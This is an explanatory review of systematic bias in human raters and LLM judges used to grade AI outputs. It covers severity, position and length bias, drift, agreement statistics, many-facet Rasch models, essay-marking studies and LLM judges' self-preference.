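# Estimating systematic bias in human raters and automated graders

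## What a grade contains besides quality

Developers and researchers measure an artificial intelligence (AI) system by grading its answers. The grader may be a human rater, an LLM judge (a large language model prompted to score or compare answers) or a program, such as a suite of unit tests that runs generated code and checks the output. People use the grades to choose which model to release, rank models publicly and train later models. Every kind of grader makes mistakes. Statisticians call these errors noise when they vary randomly, too high on one answer and too low on the next, and bias when they consistently go in the same direction.

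Grading takes two forms, which *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls single output grading and pairwise comparison. In single output grading, the grader gives one answer a score or a label, such as 70 out of 100, "toxic" or "pass". In pairwise comparison, the grader sees two answers, usually to the same prompt, and picks the better one or declares a tie.

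### The parts of a score

Take a rater who scores from 0 to 100, and an answer that deserves 70. The rater's score is a sum:

score = quality + constant bias + answer-dependent bias + drift + noise

Suppose this rater marks everything 5 points too low, gives long answers like this one 3 extra points, has become 2 points stricter since the job began, and happens to score 1 point too high today. The score is 70 − 5 + 3 − 2 + 1 = 67. Someone who sees only the 67 cannot work back to the 70.

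The constant bias of −5 is the rater's severity; a rater with a constant of +5 would be lenient. Severity can be large in practice. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) studied an AI agent that conducts live job interviews for micro1, a recruiting firm. Human reviewers scored recordings of the interviews against a rubric, and two reviewers who worked on the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations on the overall index. The standard deviation is the usual measure of how far scores spread around their mean. The paper's model also lets a reviewer's severity differ between parts of the rubric. A reviewer may be harsh about interruptions but lenient about audio quality, in which case subtracting one number from all their scores would leave both parts wrong.

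A grader's bias can depend on what it is grading, and length is a common trigger. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), LLM judges' ratings of how wordy answers were had a correlation of 0.87 with raw length, compared with 0.44 for human raters. Wordiness ratings should follow length to some degree, but the gap between the LLM judges and the human raters suggests bias.

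Constant severity cancels out in pairwise comparison, because a judge who takes 5 points off both answers still picks the same winner. Biases that treat the two answers differently remain, including position bias, the tendency to favour whichever answer comes first (or second), regardless of content. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 LLM judges for position bias by showing them each pair in both orders and measuring how far the first position's share of wins was from one half. The difference ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which gave one position about 69 percent of the wins. The same judges showed almost no preference for longer answers under the study's single rubric. Evidence of a length bias in one grading task therefore does not reliably predict one in another.

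Drift is the part that changes with time. A human rater may warm up, tire or react to the previous answer. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) extends a standard statistical model of raters so that each rater's bias can change over the scoring order and depends partly on the ability of the previous person scored. An LLM judge can also drift, for instance when its vendor updates the model without changing its name.

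### What averaging removes

Collecting more grades, the usual remedy for unreliable ones, reduces noise but doesn't remove a rater's bias. If the noise in a single grade has a standard deviation of 10 points, the noise in the mean of 100 independent grades has a standard deviation of 10/√100, or 1 point. But if those grades come from a rater who is 5 points too severe, and the answers deserve 70 on average, the mean will be close to 65. With 10,000 grades, the standard deviation of the noise in the mean falls to 0.1 points, but the mean is still close to 65, and the very narrow confidence interval makes this biased estimate look reliable.

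Zhang and Esposito write the mean of a batch of ratings as the sum of the agent's reliability, each reviewer's severity weighted by the share of the batch that the reviewer scored, and noise whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of ratings. The severity term does not depend on the number of ratings, but it changes when the shares change, as they did at micro1. One reviewer scored alone there until 21 May, when a stricter colleague joined and took roughly half of every later batch. The two differed by 0.79 standard deviations, which over half the batch lowers the mean by about 0.4. The raw trend flattened, while the trend adjusted for reviewers rose by 0.53 standard deviations between March and August.

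A bias that depends on the answer does not average out. If a rater adds 3 points to long answers, a system with 80 percent long answers gains 2.4 points on average, and one with 20 percent gains 0.6. The comparison between them is off by 1.8 points at any sample size.

Asking the same LLM judge again is an even weaker check. Norman and colleagues ran their judges several times on identical items and found two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that reproduced their own verdicts with a reliability of at least 0.95 yet had position biases above 0.10. Both are small or low-cost models, and several stronger ones had much less position bias (0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6). But repeatability doesn't rule out bias in any judge, since one that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. A deterministic test suite is the extreme case, because it returns the same verdict every time and so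 all its error is bias.

Adding different graders helps only to the extent that their biases differ and offset one another, so any biases they share remain. The *LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* paper raises this objection to the standard defences for LLM judges, which are using several models, reporting how well they agree and reversing the order of answers. As an example of a shared bias, it reports that LLM judges' ratings of a model's behaviour agreed with that model's description of itself, while human ratings of the same samples did not.

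### What agreement statistics miss

Before trusting a grader, evaluators usually compare its scores with reference labels, which they accept as correct. Whether the comparison reveals a bias depends on the statistic they use. Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Suppose the reference scores for four answers are 60, 70, 80 and 90, and a grader scores each answer 10 points lower, at 50, 60, 70 and 80. The correlation is exactly 1, but with a pass mark of 65, three answers pass under the reference scores and only two under the grader's.

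*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about LLM judges, and *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) measures an example. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten elements, using answers built so that the correct verdict on every element was known. Over 180 answers, the judge's totals correlated with the true totals at 0.921 but were too high by an average of 0.46 elements per answer. The judge accepted 10.4 percent of the elements that were absent (95 percent interval 5.5 to 15.5), a specificity of 89.6 percent, and rejected 0.1 percent of those that were present, a sensitivity of 99.9 percent.

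Many evaluators prefer Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance. If p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e the share that two graders would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label, then kappa = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e). Kappa does fall when a severe grader fails answers that ought to pass. It does not reveal that severity was the cause. Consider 100 answers of which the reference passes 50, and three graders who each get 20 of them wrong:

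| Grader | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed | Total passed | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 20 | 0 | 30 | 80% | 0.60 |
| Lenient | 0 | 20 | 70 | 80% | 0.60 |
| Noisy, no overall bias | 10 | 10 | 50 | 80% | 0.60 |

A system's pass rate would be 30, 70 or 50 percent depending on the grader, but kappa is the same for all three.

Kappa also moves with things other than the grader. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) notes that it becomes unstable when one label is much more common than the other, because the correction then discounts most of the agreement as chance. In the results of Norman and colleagues, GPT-4o on the benchmark MT-Bench and GPT-4o-mini on another, RewardBench, both matched about 83 percent of the human labels, yet their kappas were 0.45 and 0.62. (The raw percentages leave out pairs that humans called ties,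 which may explain some of the gap.)

The size and direction of a grader's bias need separate statistics. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports mean absolute error beside correlation because a judge whose scores are off by a constant amount can correlate well with human scores and still be far from them. It checks pass/fail agreement separately. Mean absolute error doesn't show whether a grader is severe or lenient, so an evaluator who wants to know this should also report the average of grader score minus reference score and, for pass/fail labels, the rates of false passes and false fails.

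### Too low compared with what?

All of these calculations presuppose a reference, and there are three common candidates.

Verifiable answers are the strongest labels where they exist. A sum has a correct result, and a biopsy eventually shows whether the radiologist saw a tumour. Such labels can be slow and expensive to get, and they cover only what someone can verify. A test suite may establish that a program returns the right output on the tested inputs, but not whether anyone could maintain the code. The suite is also itself a grader, with omissions its authors may not have noticed.

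Researchers also use expert consensus to score open-ended answers. Han and colleagues had three trained annotators score each of 1,994 items and averaged their scores. The annotators agreed well, with a mean pairwise kappa of 0.80, but averaging discards the minority view and keeps any error that all three make. In *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) raise a further objection to majority votes, which treat a comment that 60 percent of raters find abusive the same as one that 90 percent find abusive, although missing the second is arguably worse.

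Resnick and colleagues propose instead scoring the grader against one rater at a time and averaging the results, which makes the typical rater the reference. A grader that calls both comments harmless then agrees with 40 percent of raters on the first and 10 percent on the second. Resnick and colleagues defend this method where there is no correct answer, or where obvious mistakes do more harm than borderline ones. Where there is a correct answer and all mistakes are equally harmful, they recommend true labels, and they prove that no fixed number of raters is guaranteed to be an adequate substitute.

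Using the typical rater as the reference also hides any bias the whole pool shares. If every rater is 5 points lenient, each looks unbiased beside the average. This is a particular concern with LLM judges, which often agree more with each other than with people, according to comparative studies described in *Query-Document Dense Vectors*. Any reference can also become outdated. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses frozen human labels to distinguish changes in the judge from changes in the system, but acknowledges that the labels lose their meaning if the standard behind the rubric shifts.

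### Items with several defensible ratings

Some items have no single correct label to deviate from. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan et al., 2025) uses the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where the criteria can reasonably be read in more than one way, so that a single careful rater could accept several ratings. Most rating tasks still require the rater to choose one.

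In a hypothetical example, a human and an LLM judge must each label 100 comments "toxic" or "not toxic". On 60 the answer is clear and they agree. On the other 40 both would accept either label, but when in doubt the human picks "not toxic" and the judge picks "toxic". Their recorded labels therefore agree only 60 percent of the time, and compared with the human, the judge appears to flag 40 comments too many. If the instructions had let them select every label they found reasonable, which Guerdan and colleagues call a response set, they would have agreed on all 100.

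The judge's tendency here is worth measuring because it is systematic and shifts the count of toxic comments by 40. But calling it an error requires a rule for doubtful cases, and the rubric has none. Subtracting the difference between the judge and the human would only replace the judge's tendency with the human's. Guerdan and colleagues therefore split the variation in human ratings into real differences of interpretation, lapses of attention, and the effect of forcing raters to choose, and only the lapses are plainly mistakes.

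The distinction affects which judge an evaluator chooses. Across 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that judges selected with the standard forced-choice check performed up to 31 percent worse than those selected with response sets. But they also measured performance by agreement with response sets, a standard that a reader who wants firm yes-or-no labels need not accept.

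### Identification

Guerdan and colleagues prove that more forced-choice ratings could not have revealed which answers the raters found acceptable, even if raters never make mistakes, unless the options include one for every combination a rater might endorse (such as "maybe" for those who find both yes and no reasonable). Statisticians call this a failure of identification. A quantity is identified if unlimited data would determine its value. Here, different values could produce exactly the same data, so more ratings of the same kind cannot distinguish between them.

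The recoverable labels in the Civil Comments dataset, a collection of online comments with toxicity ratings, combine "not toxic" with "hard to say". Guerdan and colleagues therefore had to assume how often people who chose that label would also have accepted "toxic". Their assumption affected which of five judges came closest to the human decisions about which comments to suppress. It was Claude Sonnet 3.5 for shares of up to 20 percent and Mistral Small for shares of 30 percent and above, and the ratings are consistent with either assumption.

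Resnick and colleagues give an example with objective answers, in which human labels are right on 90 of 100 items and a classifier agrees with the labels on 90. The classifier could be right on all 100 items, disagreeing only where the labels are wrong, or on just 80, repeating all 10 of the humans' mistakes and adding 10 of its own. Knowing the humans' error rate is not enough to determine the classifier's accuracy, which also depends on how often the humans and the classifier make the same mistakes.

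Statistics that need no reference labels have the same problem. Zhu computed KR-20, which measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank the answers, and got 0.5223 from the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 from error-free verdicts. In Zhu's simulations, judges with error rates of 10 and 20 percent produced nearly equal coefficients, 0.451 and 0.457, when the second judge graded answers that varied more in quality.

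A different kind of data or an added assumption restores identification. True labels on a sample of items would settle the Resnick example. Zhang and Esposito had no true labels, but their reviewers overlapped within batches. As long as nobody steered the harder recordings to one reviewer, a gap between two reviewers' scores in the same batch reflects a difference in severity, since the agent was the same for both. To track changes in the agent between batches, they also had to assume that each reviewer's severity stayed constant. If both reviewers had become stricter by the same amount in July, the scores would have looked the same as if the agent had got worse.

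## Severity and other stable habits of raters

Examination boards had to deal with biased graders long before AI developers did. An essay exam may have dozens of markers, but only one or two read each essay, so a candidate who gets a harsh marker can fail with work that another marker would have passed. Researchers in educational measurement therefore studied the habits that markers carry from one essay to the next, and people who evaluate AI systems have started to adopt their terms and statistical methods.

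Severity is the most common of these habits, according to Thomas Eckes's handbook chapter *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (Council of Europe, 2009). A rater with central tendency avoids the ends of the scale, and might give only 3s, 4s and 5s on a 7-point scale. Halo means that an overall impression affects all the sub-scores, so an elegantly written answer also gets high marks for accuracy, even if its facts are wrong. Scale compression means that scores rise too slowly as quality rises. If three answers deserve 20, 50 and 90 points and the grader awards 35, 50 and 70, the weak answer gains 15 points and the strong one loses 20.

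Adding a constant to every score corrects for severity, but if a rater compresses the scale, the scores will still be wrong at one end or both. Halo may hardly affect the total score, but it distorts the scores on individual criteria, which a developer needs to decide what to fix.

Training does not make raters interchangeable, as the Council of Europe chapter shows with marks from the TestDaF. Two trained specialists marked the same 21 essays on a four-level scale and agreed on five. On the other 16, the same rater always gave the higher mark, by two levels in six cases. The average gap was about one level, yet the two raters ranked the essays fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.66.

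### The many-facet Rasch model

In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a model of test results in which the chance of a right answer depends only on the ability of the person and the difficulty of the question. Linacre (1989), in *Many-faceted Rasch measurement*, a dissertation at the University of Chicago, extended it to "facets" such as raters. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, write the version for scored answers like this:

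log [ P(score is c+1) / P(score is c) ] = answer quality − rater severity − criterion difficulty − threshold c

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that a rater gives the higher of two neighbouring scores, measured in units called logits. At 0 logits both scores are equally likely, and at 1 logit the higher one is about 2.7 times as likely as the lower. On the right, each answer has a single value for quality and each rater a single value for severity. Criterion difficulty accounts for high marks being harder to get on one dimension of a rubric, such as relevance, than on another, such as fluency. The thresholds describe the scale itself, so the last threshold is high if raters reserve the top score for near-perfect work.

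For example, a rater of severity 0 might score an answer of quality 1 on a criterion of difficulty 0, using a scale of 1 to 5 with thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The log-odds of a 4 over a 3 are 1 − 0 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, so a 4 is about 1.65 times as likely as a 3. Calculating all four steps this way gives an expected score of 3.9. A rater who is one logit more severe has an expected score of 3.0 for the same answer. For an excellent answer of quality 3, the extra severity lowers the expected score by only 0.3 points, from 4.8 to 4.5, because neither rater can score above 5. The effect of severity therefore can't be represented by subtracting a fixed number of points from every score.

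To fit the model, a program adjusts the parameters until the expected totals match the observed ones. It starts with a guess for every parameter and computes the expected score for each rating in the data. If rater A gave 640 points in all and the expected total is 700, the program raises A's severity. If an answer received more points than expected, the program raises its estimated quality. It also adjusts the thresholds to match the expected number of 1s, 2s, 3s and so on to the number the raters gave. It repeats these steps until all the totals agree. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, which Linacre wrote for users of his software, explains that the parameter values are then the maximum-likelihood estimates, the values that make the observed ratings most probable. The totals include only the ratings that raters gave, so no rater has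 to score every answer.

### Why raters must share answers

Suppose rater A scores only the answers of model X, with a mean of 7, and rater B scores only those of model Y, with a mean of 6. X may be one point better, or A may be one point more lenient, or Y may be better and A more lenient still. The difference in quality cannot be identified from these scores. According to Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, the software then prints one of infinitely many equally good solutions, and an analyst who overlooks the software's warning may mistake that solution for a finding.

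If both raters also score a common set of answers and A's scores average 1.5 points higher, adding 1.5 points to B's scores puts them on A's standard. This raises Y's mean from 6 to 7.5, which is 0.5 above X's and reverses the order of the raw means.

Y's lead is only as certain as the estimated 1.5-point gap between A and B. If that gap varies from answer to answer with a standard deviation of 2 points, 50 shared answers estimate it with a standard error of 0.28 (2/√50). The 95 percent interval for Y's lead then runs from about −0.05 to 1.05, even if the two means contain no other error. With 200 shared answers, the interval narrows to about 0.2 to 0.8. The correction also assumes that the gap on the shared answers holds for the rest. If A is lenient only toward X, that leniency will not appear in shared answers drawn from other models.

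Links between raters can be indirect. If raters A and B mark some of the same answers, and so do B and C, the model can compare A with C. The TestDaF data in the Council of Europe chapter cover 307 essays, each marked by two of 17 raters, and an eighteenth rater marked two essays from every colleague's pile. Those 34 extra marks ensured that the analysts could compare all 18 raters. Plans like this can fail. *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity* describes raters who were supposed to change partners but might never do so, leaving pairs that share no answers with anyone else. It recommends starting the analysis when the first ratings come in.

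Once data collection is over, an analyst who has no links between raters must make an assumption. If answers were assigned to raters at random, the analyst can assume that each rater's answers had the same average quality and treat the remaining difference in scores as severity. This doesn't work when rater A scored only model X, because it would assume away the difference between X and Y. The analyst can instead assume that the raters are equally severe, which *Judging Plans and Facets* points out is what anyone who compares raw averages already does.

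Even if every rater scores every answer, the analyst cannot estimate a severity that all the raters share. Adding one logit to every rater's severity and every answer's quality leaves each difference in the formula unchanged, so the analyst has to fix the zero point by convention, often by setting average severity to zero.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, show that the choice of zero can hide a bias that all the raters share. They had nine LLMs rate social media comments from a corpus on which 11,143 people had already answered ten questions about hatefulness. When they fitted the model to the LLMs' ratings alone, it ordered the comments much as the human ratings did (a rank correlation of 0.916) and showed which LLMs were stricter than others. When they fixed the comment and question parameters at the values estimated from the human ratings, they found that all nine LLMs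 flagged hatefulness more readily than the median human rater.

### Human ratings of OpenAI's summarisers

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2025) argues that AI developers need to correct for rater effects more than examination boards do. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish expect few large rater effects at large testing companies, which employ career raters with long training. AI developers often hire raters through crowdsourcing sites or for short projects, and a few unusual raters in a small pool can shift the results.

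The test case is a set of ratings that OpenAI released with its research on training summarisers from human feedback. Fifteen raters scored summaries of 639 news articles on 7-point scales for coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources. Most were language models trained in different ways, but the set also included human-written summaries and a baseline that copied each article's first three sentences. Only 371 summaries had scores from at least two raters. Agreement on these was modest, with weighted kappa (which gives partial credit for near misses) ranging from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy.

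Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish gave each rater a personal set of thresholds, which let them measure central tendency as well as severity. A rater with strong central tendency rarely uses the ends of the scale, so their thresholds are far apart. Most raters had severities near zero, but three were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. Rater 10, one of the severe three, also kept to the middle of the scale and stood out from the group.

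The correction changed the ranking. On the raw averages, T5, an 11-billion-parameter model, did best of the trained models, followed by a model trained on human-written news summaries and then one trained on human feedback. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback ranked highest, ahead of T5 and the human-written summaries. The weakest models stayed near the bottom. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish compare only the order because the raw scores are in points and the adjusted ones are in logits.

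The new ranking warrants caution. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they received, so a harsh rater lowered the scores of nearly all the summarisers together, and the raw comparison should already have been close to balanced. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also had to fit a separate model for each summariser, because a joint model that included the summariser as a facet was not identified. Comparing quality across separate fits requires a common zero point, and the raters' estimated severities varied from one summariser to the next, so some of the changes in rank may come from the fitting. They call the study a proof of concept, and it shows that a reasonable-looking adjustment can change which training method appears best.

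### Twelve LLM judges marking essays

LLM judges allow a cleaner experiment because every judge can score every answer. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 of them mark 2,377 student essays three times each, for about $460 in total. The work is a preprint by an independent researcher. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses before collecting data, though the record of this is in a repository that Sunkavalli controls.

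The main corpus consists of 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which awards up to 200 points on each of five competencies. The reference scores come from public essay-correction websites, which do not identify their markers. Another 1,400 essays, in English, come from a 2012 competition called ASAP, and two trained raters scored each one. The judges were models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen. All returned scores without written reasoning, so the findings may not apply to judges that write out their reasoning first.

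On the ENEM essays, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored an average of 30 points above the human reference and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 below it, a difference of 219 points (95 percent interval 212 to 226). Their correlations with the human scores were 0.50 and 0.53, and those of all 12 judges were between 0.47 and 0.56. Someone choosing a judge by correlation could have picked either without learning that their average scores differ by more than a fifth of the scale. Differences in severity accounted for 16.7 percent of the variation in scores, second only to differences between the essays. The 219-point difference does not depend on the anonymous human markers, because their scores only set the zero point for measuring severity.

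On the ASAP essays, the mean scores of the two trained human raters differed by 0.7 to 1.0 percent of the score range, depending on the essay set, while the most lenient and most severe of the 11 remaining LLM judges were 15 to 33 percent apart. (Claude Sonnet 4 had become unavailable.) A panel of 11 is more likely to contain extremes than a pair, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations and found that those of the judges were 8 to 15 times larger. However, two raters are limited evidence of how much trained people differ. The TestDaF pair described above were also trained specialists, and their average gap of one level is about a third of that exam's scale, although they were among the worst-matched of 14 pairs.

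All 11 judges were also harsher than the trained raters on all four ASAP sets, by 19 percent of the range on average.

The ranking of judges by severity changed when the rubric was reworded. When Sunkavalli rephrased the Portuguese rubric, the order stayed nearly the same (Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, was 0.89), but rephrasing the English rubric changed it more (tau was 0.56).

On the ENEM essays the judges compressed the scale, giving the weakest fifth 62 points more than the human markers did and the strongest fifth 216 fewer. Part of this is an artefact, because the essays with the lowest human scores include some that the marker scored too low by chance, and any second grader will tend to score those higher. Sunkavalli removed the artefact on the ASAP essays by sorting them by one trained rater's scores and comparing the judges' scores with the other rater's. All 11 judges still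 compressed the scale on two of the four sets. There was no compression on a third, and on the fourth, which consists of long narratives, the typical judge stretched the scale. Compression thus depends on the task, so an evaluator has to test for it on each one.

**Halo.** Sunkavalli measured halo by correlating, across criteria, the part of each sub-score that the Rasch model did not predict. The first comparison suggested more halo in the judges (0.264) than in the trained raters (0.148), but it compared Portuguese sub-scores with English ones. A repeat on the same English essays found more halo in the humans. The judges' median was 0.19 on one set, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two humans, and 0.37 on another, against 0.53 and 0.59. Sunkavalli considers the question open. The human values also depend on who is included in the model, since the same raters had values between 0.00 and 0.26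 when it was fitted to people alone. Asking for each sub-score in a separate call cut the median halo of six cheaper judges from 0.31 to 0.16.

Sunkavalli expected removing severity to change which judge agreed best with the human markers. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places, but the largest swap was 0.029 in weighted kappa, and chance could produce swaps of up to 0.107. This is weak evidence that severity doesn't matter here. The kappas of all 12 judges lay between 0.18 and 0.38, so the test could detect only swaps of at least about half that range. The test also covered only the ranking of judges, not whether changing the judge would reorder the systems being assessed.

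In all five comparisons of an older and a newer model from the same provider, severity changed by more than chance would explain.

| Change of judge | Change in mean score (of 1,000) | Change in weighted kappa, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
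| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

The direction varied even within one model family, so the size of the last change does not predict the next. Sunkavalli had predicted that severity would change but agreement with human scores would not, yet agreement clearly changed in four of the five cases. A drop in agreement can therefore alert an evaluator to a new version, but it does not show the size or direction of the shift. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions gave at least an 86 percent chance of detecting each of four shifts. Detecting the fifth, a 19-point change, took about 100 essays.

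### What calibration repaired

Sunkavalli then tried correcting each judge's scores by subtracting its average difference from human scores on a small calibration sample. Without correction, the judges' typical error on new ENEM essays (the root mean squared difference from the human score) was 191 points. The correction reduced it to 167 points with 10 calibration essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100, so 10 essays gave about three quarters of the improvement that 100 did.

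More complex corrections added little. Fitting a straight line, which can also undo some compression, gave 154 points, but the difference from 160 is within the uncertainty at this sample size. Matching the judge's percentiles to the human ones did worse, at 178 points, because 100 essays are too few to estimate a whole distribution.

The remaining error of about 150 to 160 points has two sources that these data cannot separate. A judge may consistently undervalue one kind of essay and overvalue another, which no single offset can fix. The human scores also contain errors. The ASAP essays allow a clearer comparison because their benchmark is the disagreement between two trained raters. Even before any correction for severity, the best judge beat that benchmark on one of four sets and did worse than it on the other three.

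What this means for individual students depends on the pass mark. With a pass mark of 600 on the ENEM scale, Amazon's Nova Lite failed 56 percent of all essays that should have passed according to the human scores, counted as a share of the whole corpus. An offset from 100 calibration essays cut these false fails to 10 percent but raised the false passes from 1 to 16 percent. About a quarter of the essays remained on the wrong side of the mark. Calibration does much better with averages. A cohort marked by Sonnet 4.5 and then by Sonnet 4.6 would appear to have declined by 133 points, and recalibrating each version on 100 essays reduced the false decline to 0.1 points on average, with a standard deviation of 6.6 between repetitions. (For pass rates, evaluators can also correct with the judge's sensitivity and specificity.)

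A calibration is valid only for the rubric it was made with. When Sunkavalli asked for one overall score instead of five sub-scores on the same essays, the judges' severity changed by amounts ranging from −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores.

### When ratings do not fit the model

The essay scores fitted the Rasch model badly. Infit, the usual check, compares the squared differences between observed and expected scores with the size the model predicts, and should be close to 1. In Sunkavalli's data it ranged from 0.11 to 0.78, so the scores were more regular than independent judgements would be. Halo would produce this pattern. The model treats an essay's five sub-scores as separate pieces of evidence, so if one impression determines them all, the estimate looks more precise than it is.

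Psychometricians disagree about what to do when ratings fit a model poorly. Most statisticians would look for a model that describes the data better. Followers of Rasch keep the model and question the data. In the words of the Winsteps explanation, "the latent variable is the truth", and ratings that depart from the model distort it. Such ratings may reveal a bored rater or a faulty answer key, which should be fixed at the source. Sachdeva and Boudol likewise treat poor fit as information about the questions, the raters or the concept, not as a reason to change the model.

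The Council of Europe chapter gives invariance as the main reason to prefer Rasch models to more flexible ones. In a Rasch model, when one rater scores two answers, the log-odds differ by the quality of the first answer minus the quality of the second. The rater's severity cancels, so the difference is the same for every rater. The more flexible models add a discrimination parameter for how sharply each rater separates good answers from bad, and multiply quality minus severity by it. The difference between the two answers then depends on which rater scores them, because it doubles for a rater with a discrimination of 2 and halves for one with 0.5.

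The objection to Rasch models is that they ignore real differences in how sharply raters separate good answers from bad. Since the estimates depend only on total scores, a careless rater's marks count as much as a careful one's. More flexible models can give each rater their own discrimination or thresholds, or let severity change over time, but they need enough data to estimate these differences. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish warn that many of their estimates of central tendency rest on small samples and may be noisy.

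Sachdeva and Boudol used the Rasch approach and found that the thresholds for the LLM raters were out of order on the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, so the five answer options did not work as a graded scale. Agreement statistics did not reveal this, and on the violence question the LLMs agreed well with each other (0.758 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect). The Rasch remedy is to merge options until the scale works, as the creators of the corpus had done for human raters. But Sachdeva and Boudol also added terms that let each LLM's severity vary by question, and 30 of the 90 terms differed significantly from zero. The LLMs applied the overall label "hate speech" more freely than their general severity predicted, and were mostly more reluctant on the three extreme questions. The two camps may therefore fit similar equations, but the Rasch camp uses the extra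 terms to diagnose the instrument, while others would use them to adjust the scores.

Cong and colleagues keep the simple model and study what it leaves unexplained. They fitted it separately to eight human raters and 17 open-weight LLM judges who had scored the same 1,600 summaries on four criteria. The model fit both groups well overall, and the two sets of quality estimates had a correlation of 0.37. They then computed the average distance between actual and expected scores for each summary and criterion, and found a correlation of only 0.145 between people and LLMs. The LLMs had particular trouble with factual consistency, where 75 percent of cases had errors above the LLMs' own median, compared with 51 percent for the human raters. The obvious use is to send such cases to a person. Fitting a better model or cleaning the data would not have identified them.

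For AI evaluation, the choice depends partly on whether the ratings can still be redone. A developer with an LLM judge can rewrite the rubric and score everything again for a few hundred dollars, which makes the Rasch advice to repair the instrument practical. A researcher with an old set of human ratings cannot go back to the raters, and dropping those who fit the model badly may also remove a legitimate minority view. A more flexible model is then the better option, provided the raters scored enough of the same answers to estimate it. In either case, checking the result against simple averages is worthwhile wherever the design allows. Sunkavalli did this for the essay judges, and their order from most lenient to most severe was the same in the raw averages as in two separate estimations of the model, which fit the data badly.

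## Graders that favour their own model's answers

The basic Rasch model assumes that each rater is equally severe with everyone they rate. That assumption can fail when an LLM judge scores answers from the model it runs on, as happens when a developer uses its best model to compare that model with a competitor's. Self-preference is the credit such a judge gives its own model's answers beyond what their quality and the judge's general leniency would explain.

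A judge can appear to favour its own model's answers for two other reasons. Those answers may be better, in which case a fair judge would also score them higher. Or the judge may be lenient, scoring every model's answers above the human ratings, including its own model's.

### Separating favouritism from quality and leniency

Suppose a judge gives its own model an average of 8.4 and a rival 7.5, while human raters give the two models 7.3 and 7.0. The judge's raw gap is 0.9 points. The judge exceeds the human raters by 0.5 on the rival, which is its general leniency, and by 1.1 on its own model. The difference between 1.1 and 0.5 is self-preference:

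8.4 = 7.3 (quality) + 0.5 (general leniency) + 0.6 (self-preference)

Looking only at the judge's scores would give a bias of 0.9, and comparing the judge with humans only on answers from its own model would give 1.1. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) points to both shortcuts in earlier research.

The calculation mainly assumes that the human raters do not favour either model. Self-preference here is the judge's gap minus the human gap, so any human favouritism shifts the estimate by the same amount. If the raters overrate the judge's model by 0.2 because they like its confident tone, the real quality gap is 0.1 and self-preference is 0.8. If they underrate it by 0.6, the real gap is 0.9 and the judge has no self-preference. More ratings from the same people would not reveal the error.

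A second assumption is that the judge otherwise scores answers as humans do. A judge that gives more credit for length than people do will appear to favour its own model if that model writes long answers. The extra points are undeserved either way, but anyone trying to fix the problem needs to know the cause, because another judge that gives too much credit for length would award them too.

The third assumption is that one point on the human scale equals one point on the judge's. If one human point instead corresponds to two of the judge's points, the quality gap of 0.3 accounts for 0.6 of the judge's gap, leaving only 0.3 for self-preference. Average scores for two models aren't enough to check this assumption. Checking it requires answers of varying quality from models other than the judge's own.

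### The regression in *Play Favorites*

Spiliopoulou and colleagues extend the subtraction to many judges and models with a linear regression:

judge's score = constant + judge's leniency + slope × human score + self-preference + family preference + dimension effect + noise

Each judge has its own slope, which allows for stretching or compression of the scale. The self-preference term applies only when a judge scores its own model, and the family term only when it scores another model from the same family, such as an older Claude model. The dimension effect covers differences between criteria such as helpfulness and conciseness. Least squares chooses the values that minimise the squared prediction errors. In effect, it draws a line through the judge's scores for unrelated models and measures how far the scores for the judge's own model lie above that line. With a slope of 0.8, a self-preference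 of 0.25 and the other terms at zero, an answer that humans score 0.5 gets 0.40 from the judge if an unrelated model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge's own model did.

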